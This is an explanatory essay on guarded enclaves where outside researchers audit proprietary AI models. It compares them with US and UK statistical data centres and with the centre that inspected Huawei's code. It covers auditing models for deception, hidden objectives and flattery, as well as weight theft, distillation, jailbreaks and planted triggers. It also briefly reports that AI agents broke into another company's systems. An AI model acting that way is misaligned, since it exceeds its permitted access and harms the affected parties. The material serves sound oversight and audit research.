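# Secure Research Enclaves for Studying Proprietary AI Models

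## Why outsiders would study a closed AI model in a guarded room

A secure research enclave is a guarded place where approved outsiders study an AI model that its developer keeps secret. They work under supervision, and someone checks anything they want to take out. Statistical offices, courts and security agencies have long run similar rooms for other kinds of secrets. The idea of using them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, is only a few years old, and the first arrangements that resemble it appeared in 2026. Outside researchers want to examine the inner workings of these models to learn what the models can do and whether they deceive their users. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry that visitors with that access could also take a copy of the model.

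### What the developer guards

Copying a model means copying its weights. A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to guess the next fragment of text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. Training adjusts them little by little, over enormous quantities of text, until the guesses are good. The weights hold most of what a developer pays for in training, and they are just a file. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, experimented on an openly published model with 72 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 144 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Closed frontier models are probably larger, though their developers rarely publish the size.

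Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without paying the developer or being monitored by it. A rival gets the results of the training for free. A criminal gets a model whose safety training is easy to remove. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that training.

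The developer also cannot take a copy back. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, a language model then under development, to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, turned up on BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors as well as inadequate protection. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but training a new model leaves every copy of the old one working. Licence terms also offer little protection once weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly published models, cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which their licence forbade, as a sign of this.

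### How far in an outsider can see

Companies can give outsiders partial access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how much of the model an evaluator can reach, how much the company discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator gets.

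At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's responses. The company can still offer more than the public gets: a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, checkpoints (saved copies from earlier in training), or the model's written reasoning. An evaluator can test whether the model will explain how to make a given poison when asked in five hundred different ways, but no number of prompts can rule out that some other wording or a hidden trigger phrase would work.

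Grey-box access, at AL2, exposes some of the model's internals. The evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator test whether a dangerous ability that the developer trained away returns after a little retraining, which prompts alone cannot show. Grey-box access does not reveal whether a model that gives a false answer represents the true one internally.

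An evaluator needs white-box access (AL3) for that, which includes the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor suspects that a model flatters users by tailoring its answers to their politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model can do no more than collect cases in which it did not. Access to the activations also lets the auditor train a small program to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program can't tell, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on, which is much better evidence that it doesn't flatter users this way.

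Even white-box access does not show where a behaviour came from. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), one researcher says that without the training data it is hard to know whether a worrying behaviour reproduces something in the data or is the model's own generalisation. The material that would settle this includes training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results, and Casper and colleagues call access to it "outside-the-box access". Charnock and colleagues include such material in their access levels, so full AL3 access would include much of it.

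### Whether prompts are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that audits through prompts alone are insufficient. There are too many possible inputs to search, so the results depend on which prompts the auditors think to try. A developer that knows the test can tune the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also cannot tell whether a response comes from the model itself or from the filters around it. They cannot rely on the model's explanations of its answers, which often don't match how it reached them. Full access also makes failures easier to find. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to open models, then applied them to the closed ones.

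Companies have argued the opposite. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But researchers made a more modest version of it to Bucknall and Trager in 2023, saying that much useful evaluation still needed only prompts and that the methods for reading a model's internals were too immature to support confident claims about safety.

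Later experiments support Casper and colleagues, with a large qualification. In a 2025 auditing game cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to prompts did not. Goyal and colleagues then measured how much access to a model's internals helps. They trained small detectors to tell a language model's lies from its honest replies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without any internals averaged 0.90. With a single internal layer, 100 conversations were enough to reach 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

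Another test measured how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to internals hardly mattered there, and most of the improvement came from more queries. This makes sense because the gap between two average outputs can be measured from the outputs alone. The lie detectors also generalized poorly. On kinds of lie they had not met in training, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and for some kinds more access made the results worse. The case for access to internals is therefore strong for studying deception and hidden objectives and weak for fairness statistics, but the detectors that would justify it are not yet reliable. The language models in these tests were also open ones with at most 72 billion weights, well short of the frontier.

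### An interface, a room or a contract

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard for deeper access, which a developer can combine.

The technical approach is a research interface that lets auditors run whatever procedures they like on the model remotely, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The paper's term for this is "de facto white-box" access, meaning that auditors can do everything with the model except copy it. In one variant, auditors write their tests against a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real model and data.

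Casper and colleagues briefly discuss a physical safeguard, in which auditors work in a guarded room on the developer's premises with unrestricted white-box access to the model. They cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from some 80 countries, visit nuclear sites in person. They expect on-site access to be more flexible than access through an interface, with a lower risk of leaks. But they caution that without the backing of outside law, a company may not be able to enforce its rules on visitors as firmly as on employees.

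Confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement, and rules against conflicts of interest are legal safeguards borrowed from financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think that if these are enforced, auditors could be about as safe as the company's own staff. Staff may even be the greater risk in one respect, because rivals keep hiring them.

Bucknall and Trager had worked on the same problem a few months earlier, and the enclave idea comes from both papers. An earlier source is *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, published in 2022 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which suggested special researcher logins with deeper access than customers get. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and proposed a research interface with stable model versions, output probabilities, fine-tuning and better documentation. They left out the model's internals, partly because the methods that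 use them were new and partly because internals are so sensitive. They note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the approximate weights without much difficulty.

Probably the best argument for a guarded room is that researchers can study a model's inner workings there without taking away a copy. They need access to almost everything; one told Bucknall and Trager that the work takes "full code access to the model in some complicated way". An interface that gave them enough access would also send out enough numbers to rebuild the model. In a room with no outside connection, they can look at the same numbers, but 72 billion are too many to memorise.

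Companies built little of this at first. Outside evaluators still typically had black-box access in January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues. That month, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under a European code of practice.

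In May 2026 the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) specified "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy one building and limit how fast data can flow out. Fine-tuning and the study of model internals happen inside them. The specification covers machines, but an enclave could also contain a room for visitors. That summer three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had seven agreed questions, and Goyal and colleagues point out that they could not query the main model involved. By the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI were admitting outside evaluators for longer stays. Some researchers would rather replace the room with sealed hardware, meaning processors that hide the model even from whoever operates them.

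### What could go wrong

The fullest list of the dangers comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and further consultations, with 39 experts in all, some of them from the AI companies. They name seven security risks:

- Model theft: someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means querying a model on a huge scale and training another on its answers.
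- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger, and every later user gets the altered version.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone words a prompt, or hides instructions in a document, so that the model ignores its safety rules. The model itself stays the same.
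- Accidental exposure: secret material gets out by mistake, as LLaMA did.
- Credential compromise: an intruder uses an evaluator's stolen login.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access outlasts the job and somebody exploits it.

A guarded room protects against some of these risks better than others. A stolen login is of little use if it works only at a desk behind a guard, and access is hard to prolong if it ends when the researcher leaves the room. The room does less to prevent capability reconstruction, because researchers will still remember what they understood about a company's training methods.

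Hurel and colleagues then rate each kind of access as a low, medium or high contributor to each risk, and to a model's use for real-world harm. Writing to a model's internals, which means changing its weights, activations or safety controls, is rated worst overall, with high ratings for manipulation, safety bypass, harmful use and persistence. Reading the internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure, so it is the more dangerous of the two if the main concern is losing the weights.

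Fine-tuning counts as write access, and AL2 already includes it. This is in tension with the view of Charnock and colleagues that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that companies can readily provide it. The risk depends largely on which copy the evaluator changes. If the altered model goes back into service, it endangers its users. Far fewer people are in danger if the altered copy stays in the enclave and the developer deletes it afterwards, though the evaluator temporarily has a model with its safeguards off.

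The other result is that every kind of access carries some risk. Plain prompting, among the safest kinds overall, still rates high for safety bypass and medium for theft, because distillation needs only prompts. A company that allows only prompting therefore still faces these risks, and it gives up what deeper audits might find.

Google, one of the developers whose models outsiders want to study, gave financial support to the RUSI project. The ratings are expert judgements informed by published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and want them corrected using real data from evaluations. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the incidents they cite did not involve evaluators.

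### Four questions for every enclave

An enclave for AI models can borrow from older guarded rooms, and asking the same four questions about each makes them comparable. These questions overlap with the Five Safes, the checklist that statistical offices use for confidential data.

1. Who enters? Meta had approved the researchers who received LLaMA, and the model leaked anyway.
2. What can they do inside? This covers the level of access, the tools and computing power, and the time.
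3. What leaves? Findings have to get out or the visit was pointless, and the weights must not. Logs, activations and details of training methods fall somewhere between.
4. Who decides? Bucknall and Trager wanted a board independent of the company's own research to rule on applications. At OpenAI's offices the company itself could strike any non-public information from the investigators' report.

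## Statistical research data centres and the Five Safes

Statistical offices have been answering these four questions since the 1990s. The US Census Bureau holds microdata, the individual records behind its censuses and surveys, including what each firm sold and what each household earned. Respondents were promised confidentiality, and Title 13, the law that governs the Bureau, makes breaking that promise a crime. Economists want the records because an industry average can't explain why one firm grew while another closed. The Bureau lets approved outsiders study them in locked rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. According to the Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, there were 37 in February 2026, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve Banks.

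In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero used the gradual opening of new centres to measure their effect on what economists publish. They found that the centres increased the use of confidential data and helped applied economists publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals.

### From proposal to oath

An economist who wants to know whether exporting breweries grow faster than others first talks to the administrator of her nearest centre, a Census Bureau employee, who will probably ask for a two- or three-page outline. She then submits a full proposal through an online portal shared by the federal statistical agencies. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require her to name every dataset she needs, explain why public data would not be enough, and write out the equations she plans to estimate. She must also describe the results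 she will want to take out, so the review of her outputs begins before she sees any records. A typical project lasts three to five years.

The benefit test is odd for an academic because the proposal must show that the main purpose of the research is to benefit Census Bureau programmes. This is required because Title 13 lets the Bureau swear in outsiders only as temporary staff who assist its work. The guidelines list 13 kinds of benefit, such as checking the quality of the Bureau's data or improving how it collects them. Business records usually include federal tax information, so the brewery project needs at least two benefits, and the Internal Revenue Service also reviews it. The economist might offer to compare the exports breweries reported in a survey with customs records and write the Bureau a technical report on the gaps.

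This test gives the data holder a lot of control over what outsiders study. The guidelines rule out regulatory and commercial purposes, and proposals are not supposed to recommend policies. The Bureau may also turn down sensitive topics. This control is tolerable in a statistical office, whose records are mostly about other people, but an AI developer with the same power could turn down the studies most likely to embarrass it.

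The economist also needs Special Sworn Status, which puts her under the same secrecy law as the Bureau's employees. Applicants go through a background investigation and fingerprinting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. Foreign nationals can apply, but everyone who enters a centre, including US citizens, must live in the United States and have lived there for at least three of the past five years.

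The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) sets out the terms of the oath. The duty of secrecy lasts for life, and disclosing confidential information can bring a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both. Nobody has a right to the status, and the economist must renew it every year and repeat her security training.

### Inside the room

The records are stored on servers in Bowie, Maryland, away from the rooms where researchers work. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* explains that researchers reach them through thin clients, terminals that display the server's screen and send back keystrokes and mouse movements. A thin client has no hard drive. The Bureau bans laptops and USB sticks, the room has no internet access, and staff log and monitor what users do. The room at Georgetown University had 12 terminals, a badge reader at the entrance and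 a round-the-clock security system with a camera, according to Georgetown FSRDC (2019).

The economist's handwritten notes must stay inside the data centre. Staff have to load any outside data or code of her own that she wants to add. Once she leaves, she can't discuss an unreleased result with her co-author, even if he has sworn the same oath and she only wants to tell him whether the exporters grew faster.

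Researchers' phones are a weak point. In September 2025 the Bureau allowed phones in the room only for emergencies, according to its website. Under the 2026 handbook, researchers can keep their phones and play downloaded music, as long as they don't call, text or browse. Most phones have a camera, and nothing in the room physically stops a researcher from photographing a screen, so the Bureau has to rely on security cameras, the oath and the threat of prison to prevent it.

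Some researchers can also work from home once they have begun their first project in a centre. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires a single approved workspace in the home and a video inspection at least once a year. Every dataset in the project must be eligible, and several agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, do not allow remote access to their data.

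### Waiting times and fees

Researchers submitted 317 applications through the portal in 2025, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from NCSES, the federal statistics centre that manages the portal. Agencies took an average of 53 days to review a request for one agency's data and 129 days for data from several. Both averages were within the official limits of 84 and 168 days, though four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets that year. Writing the proposal and completing the background investigation take additional time.

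The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly for its own data, but other agencies do. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* lists a minimum fee of $3,000 for health statistics, plus a possible $1,800 for the Special Sworn Status application. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) expected to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

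Using a secure data centre can cost more than the data. PFSRDC's *Data Access Fees*, from the centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a customary fee of $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year. The university's own researchers pay nothing.

Fees like these probably favour rich universities. Castro (2024), in *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, counted 125 member institutions, 62% of which were universities in the top US category for research activity. In a survey he presented of current and potential users, academics rated the usefulness of in-person access at 3.3 out of 5 and of online access at 4.9. For many of them, having to work on site is a barrier regardless of the fee.

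### The British route

Under Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, a researcher can use de-identified government data only if she, her project and the facility where she works are all accredited. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, the researcher shows that she has suitable qualifications or experience, then takes a training course and passes a test. Full researcher accreditation lasts five years and provisional accreditation one year, according to ADR UK, a partnership that prepares government data for research.

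Three members of a Research Accreditation Panel, at least one of them independent, then consider whether the project is lawful, ethical, transparent and in the public interest, and whether the data suit the research question. The Authority assesses the facility against the security controls in the international standard ISO 27001. It publishes the names of the accredited researchers, projects and facilities.

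The brewery study would be easier to approve here in one respect, because it would have to benefit the public rather than the office that holds the data. But the data owner must still agree to each use, so it can block a study that the panel supports. The Act also excludes data that public authorities hold for providing health services or adult social care. A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information faces up to two years in prison, less than half the American maximum.

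The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs an accredited facility, the Secure Research Service. ADR UK's *ONS launches new Research Accreditation Service* (2020) describes the online portal where researchers apply for accreditation. Researchers who live far from a secure site can use SafePods, small prefabricated rooms for one person, each with a controlled door, a camera and a screen connected to the data holder's servers. The SafePod Network, coordinated from the University of St Andrews, has placed them at universities around the UK. The pods share one design, which should spare data owners from assessing each university's room from scratch.

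### The Five Safes

The British system follows a framework that ONS staff devised in the early 2000s for a forerunner of the Secure Research Service. The economist Felix Ritchie, who then worked at ONS, was its main originator, and he set it out with Tanvi Desai and Richard Welpton in *Five Safes: Designing Data Access for Research* (2016). It breaks the decision to grant access into five questions:

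- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? The American benefit test and the British public-interest test both belong here.
- Safe people: will the researchers follow the rules? Training, background checks and oaths are the usual evidence.
- Safe settings: how far does the place prevent misuse? This covers the locked door, the thin client and the missing internet connection.
- Safe data: how much could someone learn about a person or firm from the records themselves? The US centres leave out names, addresses and Social Security numbers.
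- Safe outputs: could the published results reveal anything confidential?

Each "safe" is a matter of degree, and data holders are meant to judge all five together. Nobody controls who reads a table on a public website, or where or why, so the data themselves must be harmless. A research centre can offer much more detailed records because its other controls are strict. The phone in the room is acceptable, if at all, only because of who is holding it and what she has signed. If an office required perfect safety on each of the five separately, it would have to blur its records until anyone could safely see them, which would make the research centre unnecessary.

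The "safe data" control fits AI models badly. A statistical office can strip names from its records and still have useful data, but a developer can't obscure a model's weights much without changing the model being studied. In an enclave for AI models, the other four controls would have to make up for that.

### How two harmless tables expose one firm

The fifth heading has its own technical literature on statistical disclosure control, the methods for releasing results without revealing the records behind them. The simplest method is to require a minimum number of respondents behind every figure. If a table gives the total turnover of two breweries, each owner can subtract her own figure and learn the other's. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a US government review, quotes an agency rule that required at least three respondents. Secure services in Britain commonly use a starting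 minimum of ten.

Medians need special care because they are usually the actual value for one person or firm. Under the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), researchers instead report an average of at least 11 values around the middle.

Even a total that covers many firms can reveal one firm's figure if that firm dominates. Suppose ten breweries together sell $100 million of beer, with the largest selling $70 million and the second largest $25 million. The second brewery's owner can subtract her own sales from the total and learn that her rival sells at most $75 million, about 7% above the true figure. A dominance rule blocks a total when the largest *n* firms contribute more than *k* percent of it. In the 1994 example, one firm had to stay below 60%, so the brewery total would fail. The related p-percent rule blocks a total when the second-largest firm can use it to estimate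 the largest firm's contribution to within *p* percent. The brewery total would also fail this rule with *p* at 10. The Census Bureau keeps some of its thresholds confidential and treats revealing them as a disclosure.

These rules miss what statisticians call disclosure by differencing when they are applied to one table at a time. Suppose the economist publishes the total turnover of all 12 breweries in a county. A year later, she uses the same year's data to publish the total for those that are at least five years old.

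| Group | Firms | Total turnover | Largest firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breweries (first paper) | 12 | $60 million | 25% |
| At least five years old (second paper) | 11 | $53 million | 28% |
| Under five years old (by subtraction) | 1 | $7 million | 100% |

Each published table covers more than ten firms and has no dominant one, so each passes on its own. But only one brewery in the county is under five years old, and local people can name it. Anyone who subtracts the second total from the first learns that the brewery's turnover was $7 million. Rounding both totals to four significant digits, as the Bureau requires for regression coefficients, would help very little, because the answer would be off by $10,000 at most.

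The Census Bureau calls the group in the last row an implicit sample. If a researcher requests the same statistic for a sample and for part of it, the remainder must also pass the usual tests. She must check for implicit samples within her request, and by comparing it with her earlier releases and with other published data, including other people's projects. The comparison with other published data is hard because every new publication adds more possible subtractions. A researcher who changes her sample slightly between two papers may be unable to release the second set of results.

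The Bureau therefore also does extra review when a project releases more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in the sample. A single total for 12 breweries exceeds the second limit, so this example would probably be reviewed more closely than most.

### Who checks the results

The economist checks her own results and writes a memo that gives the number of firms behind each one. Under FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the centre's administrator then reviews the request and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer. The officer can approve it or take it to the Disclosure Review Board, which handles unusual methods, small groups and large volumes. She receives approved results by email.

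The 2026 handbook tells researchers to allow at least six weeks for this and warns that a conference deadline will not speed it up. Program code takes about a week if it contains no data. Researchers who only want to say whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant can use a faster route.

Checkers can treat thresholds in two ways. Under rules-based checking, a table with nine firms fails if the minimum is ten, whatever the circumstances. This approach is fast and consistent, and a computer can do much of it. However, it blocks some harmless results and can pass dangerous ones, as in the brewery example.

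Under principles-based checking, the threshold is only a rule of thumb, so a researcher can argue that her nine-firm table is safe, and a checker can refuse a table with fifty firms. ONS adopted this approach, and Ritchie and Mark Elliot argued for it in *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Output Statistical Disclosure Control in Remote Access Environments* (2015). The approach needs trained checkers, and researchers who don't constantly ask for exceptions. British services usually have two people check each release. The American system falls between rules-based and principles-based checking. It has firm rules, but officers can demand more evidence and a board handles hard cases.

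### What "safe" measures

Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts attacked the whole Five Safes framework in *Not Fit for Purpose* (2020). They object mainly that it contains no measurable standard of protection. An office can call its setting safe because it has sealed terminals or because its researchers signed a promise, and the framework does not favour the stronger technical measure. They also argue that it treats risk as fixed on the day of approval, although records that nobody can identify this year may become identifiable next year if someone publishes a dataset to match them against. Finally, they say the framework has little connection to existing privacy law.

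Defenders reply that the framework is a way of organising a decision, and that critics have mistaken it for a standard. Ritchie and Elizabeth Green, who discussed the criticism in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (2023), see the framework as a list of things to consider. On this view, the law, the data owner's policy and evidence about the risks have to determine the required level of protection. That seems right about the framework's purpose, but it also supports the critics' practical point. If an AI developer announced that its enclave followed the Five Safes, outsiders would know which topics it had considered but not how well it had protected the model.

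Outputs do have a measurable standard, differential privacy, which adds random noise to results and uses a mathematical parameter to limit how much any one person's record can affect what is published. The Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census after its staff used the published 2010 tables to reconstruct a record for every resident. They then matched these records to other data and confirmed the identity of about 17% of the population. The demographer Steven Ruggles argued that chance could explain much of the experiment's success.

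On June 4, 2026, the US Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, banned differential privacy and other added noise in its statistical products, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*. The department prefers coarsening, which means rounding figures or merging small areas into larger ones. APDU (2026), an association of public data users, objected that the order leaves the Bureau with two of the oldest and crudest methods.

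The research centres' February handbook says that results for small areas often need added noise. It is unclear whether the ban applies to this noise, because the Bureau does not count researchers' papers as official data products.

### Breaches and penalties

The Bureau punishes researchers for skipping the review even if they reveal nothing confidential. Suppose the economist emails her co-author a result that the Bureau would have approved. For a first offence, she temporarily loses access to the centres and receives a warning letter, normally copied to her head of department. For a second, she is banned from applying for new projects for a year, and the university president is usually told. For a third, she loses her sworn status and can never apply again. These penalties are strict, but only the reviewers can check a result against everyone else's releases, and she has bypassed them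 even if she guessed correctly that hers was safe.

If the information was confidential, the Bureau suspends the researcher's status immediately. It can then ban her for life or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. Anyone who suspects a leak of personal information must report it within one hour. The handbook gives no count of how often researchers have broken these rules, so an outsider can't tell whether breaches are rare or mostly stay hidden.

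In one of the best-documented failures, the Australian health department published medical billing records for about 10% of the population on an open website in August 2016, with coded identifiers for doctors and patients. Culnane and Rubinstein, working with the cryptographer Vanessa Teague, soon worked out how to decode the doctors' identifiers, and the department took the data down. In 2017 the three showed that individual patients could be identified from a few known facts, such as the dates of their operations or childbirths. The department had relied entirely on de-identifying the data, with no control over people, projects or settings.

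In 2018 Australia's privacy commissioner found that the department had broken privacy law, and the department gave the commissioner a binding promise to improve its procedures. The government had meanwhile proposed a bill, which Parliament never passed, to make re-identifying such data a crime. The bill could have put researchers who look for these flaws at risk of prosecution.

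## The centre in Banbury that inspected Huawei's code

In November 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Engineers there look for weaknesses in Huawei's products and can read the company's confidential source code, the instructions its programmers write. Huawei owns the centre and pays for it.

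The government wanted these checks because British phone and broadband companies were buying a lot of Huawei's equipment. The UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) estimates that in July 2019 Huawei had 44% of the market in full-fibre broadband networks and 35% in mobile access networks. It says the main worry is that China can compel its companies to act against British interests, for example by hiding malicious functions in equipment.

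### Who worked for whom

In its early years the centre had no outside supervisor. Information Age reported in *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* that a committee of MPs had raised concerns about it. The obvious objection was that Huawei's own employees were inspecting the company's code. After a review by the National Security Adviser, the government created an Oversight Board in early 2014. The terms of reference in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* divide control of the centre between Huawei and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

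| Matter | Huawei | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Owned the centre and agreed its yearly budget | Paid for an annual audit of its independence |
| Staff | Employed them | Led the appointment of senior managers and sponsored everyone's security clearance |
| Work | Supplied the code and equipment | Approved the programme of inspections |
| Oversight Board | Deputy chair and two other seats | Chair, with the final say in a dispute |

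The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All of them needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. Three people the centre had hired failed the check in 2017 and had to leave.

The network operators, NCSC and the centre planned the inspections together, partly to stop any one operator from filling the schedule with its own products. NCSC then approved the plan. It wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

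When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, the site had to pass two security assessments. British officials assessed whether it was secure enough for the work, and a team from Huawei's headquarters assessed whether it could safely hold all of the company's source code. An enclave for AI models would probably also need approval from both the government and the developer, because they worry about different losses.

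The centre sent its findings to the operators, NCSC and Huawei's own developers. The Oversight Board also published a yearly report. Huawei could ask the board to treat a matter as commercially sensitive, but the board considered such requests only as far as its duty to report security risks allowed. The board's Huawei members agreed to the 2018 and 2019 reports, which were very critical of their company.

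### How far the audit reached

Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre. They looked at its budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and at whether Huawei cooperated. They did not judge the quality of the inspections, which NCSC reviewed separately, or the centre's physical and computer security. The board also told them not to assess whether the overall arrangement was appropriate.

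The auditors found only small problems. For two years running, nobody could show them a record that NCSC had approved the inspection plan. Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days and hardware within 12 weeks, but it was often late.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* includes a finding that looks more serious. The centre's managing director controlled its money and hiring under a letter of authority from Huawei. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. The board was satisfied once Huawei had done so, but the centre's independence evidently depended on a document that the inspected company had to keep renewing.

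The board also reported that a contractual matter had in practice limited NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined that year. It said that no contract or negotiation should do this. The audit was still favourable overall, so a favourable result did not mean that the government had full control of the work.

The better evidence of independence is what the centre found.

### Hundreds of flaws and limited assurance

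In July 2018 the board told the National Security Adviser that it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei's equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* repeated this conclusion and said that Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

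The inspectors compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations, the second of which was supposed to include all the company's improvements. The first contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. Fixing a flaw in one copy would have left it in the others. The second had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

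Another problem was how the code copied data in memory. If a program copies incoming data into a space that is too small, the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take over the machine. Safer copying functions also take the size of the space as an input and won't write past it. Huawei's rules called for the safer functions, but in the code for one circuit board that handled outside traffic, the inspectors counted more than 5,000 direct uses of safe copying functions and more than 600 of unsafe ones.

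Some of the source code was also misleading. One line redefined a copying function with "SAFE" in its name so that it ignored the size limit and called the unsafe version. Anyone who read the rest of the code and trusted the name would have thought the copying was safe. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, but any attacker who knew about them might exploit them. The board also said its verdict did not mean that British networks had become less safe than the year before, because operators who knew about the flaws could plan around them.

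Huawei (2019) responded that the report had confirmed there were no backdoors in its equipment. This went further than NCSC's judgement, which covered only the origin of the defects the inspectors had found. The inspectors also could not yet show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving it. The board replied that Huawei had set a budget but had no plan for the work. The board had reason for doubt, because GCHQ had first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010, and in 2016 Huawei had rejected a report from the centre on many of the same problems.

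### The code on the desk and the program in the network

Telecoms equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions. A program called a compiler produces them from source code. Huawei compiled its code in China and sent the binaries to British operators, while the inspectors in Banbury read the source code. To know that their work applied to the real networks, the inspectors had to confirm that the binaries were built from the code they had read.

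The method is simple in principle:

1. Huawei gives the centre the source code for a product, along with the compiler and the other tools that built it.
2. The centre builds its own binary from them.
3. It compares this binary with the one Huawei released to customers.
4. If the two match, apart from differences the inspectors can explain, the code they read is the code in the network.

The board called this binary equivalence. The two files don't have to be identical, since a build may record harmless details such as the time it ran.

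Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a selection of the source code from its archives, so the inspectors had been working from incomplete material. By December 2017, headquarters had sent the code for all these products again, and every new package contained more code than the old one.

The second step failed because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. Some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same source code, and others changed their output according to settings on the machine. Huawei built its software on virtual machines, or simulated computers, that often contained leftovers from earlier builds. Components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents.

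Huawei and the centre started with four products. By the 2018 report they could rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, and the board expected the work on all of Huawei's products in Britain to be finished by mid-2020. A year after that report, no operator had been able to install the matching version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks could not provide. The centre had not finished checking the other three products. The board doubted whether it was worth continuing product by product, and NCSC wanted Huawei to redesign its whole build process.

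By the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei had supplied eight builds that met NCSC's standard. It promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from that December.

A match would have shown only that the inspectors were looking at the right code, not that the software was any good. Every update also needs a new match.

### Which model is in the room?

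The same problem arises for AI: how does a researcher know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses?

Checking that the inspected copy matches the deployed one is in one respect easier for a model than for the code in Banbury, because a model's weights run directly. The enclave can compute a hash of the weights, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one weight does. If the researcher's copy and the file on the company's public servers have the same hash, the weights are the same. But the researcher has to trust the company about what those servers are running, unless special hardware provides a cryptographic proof.

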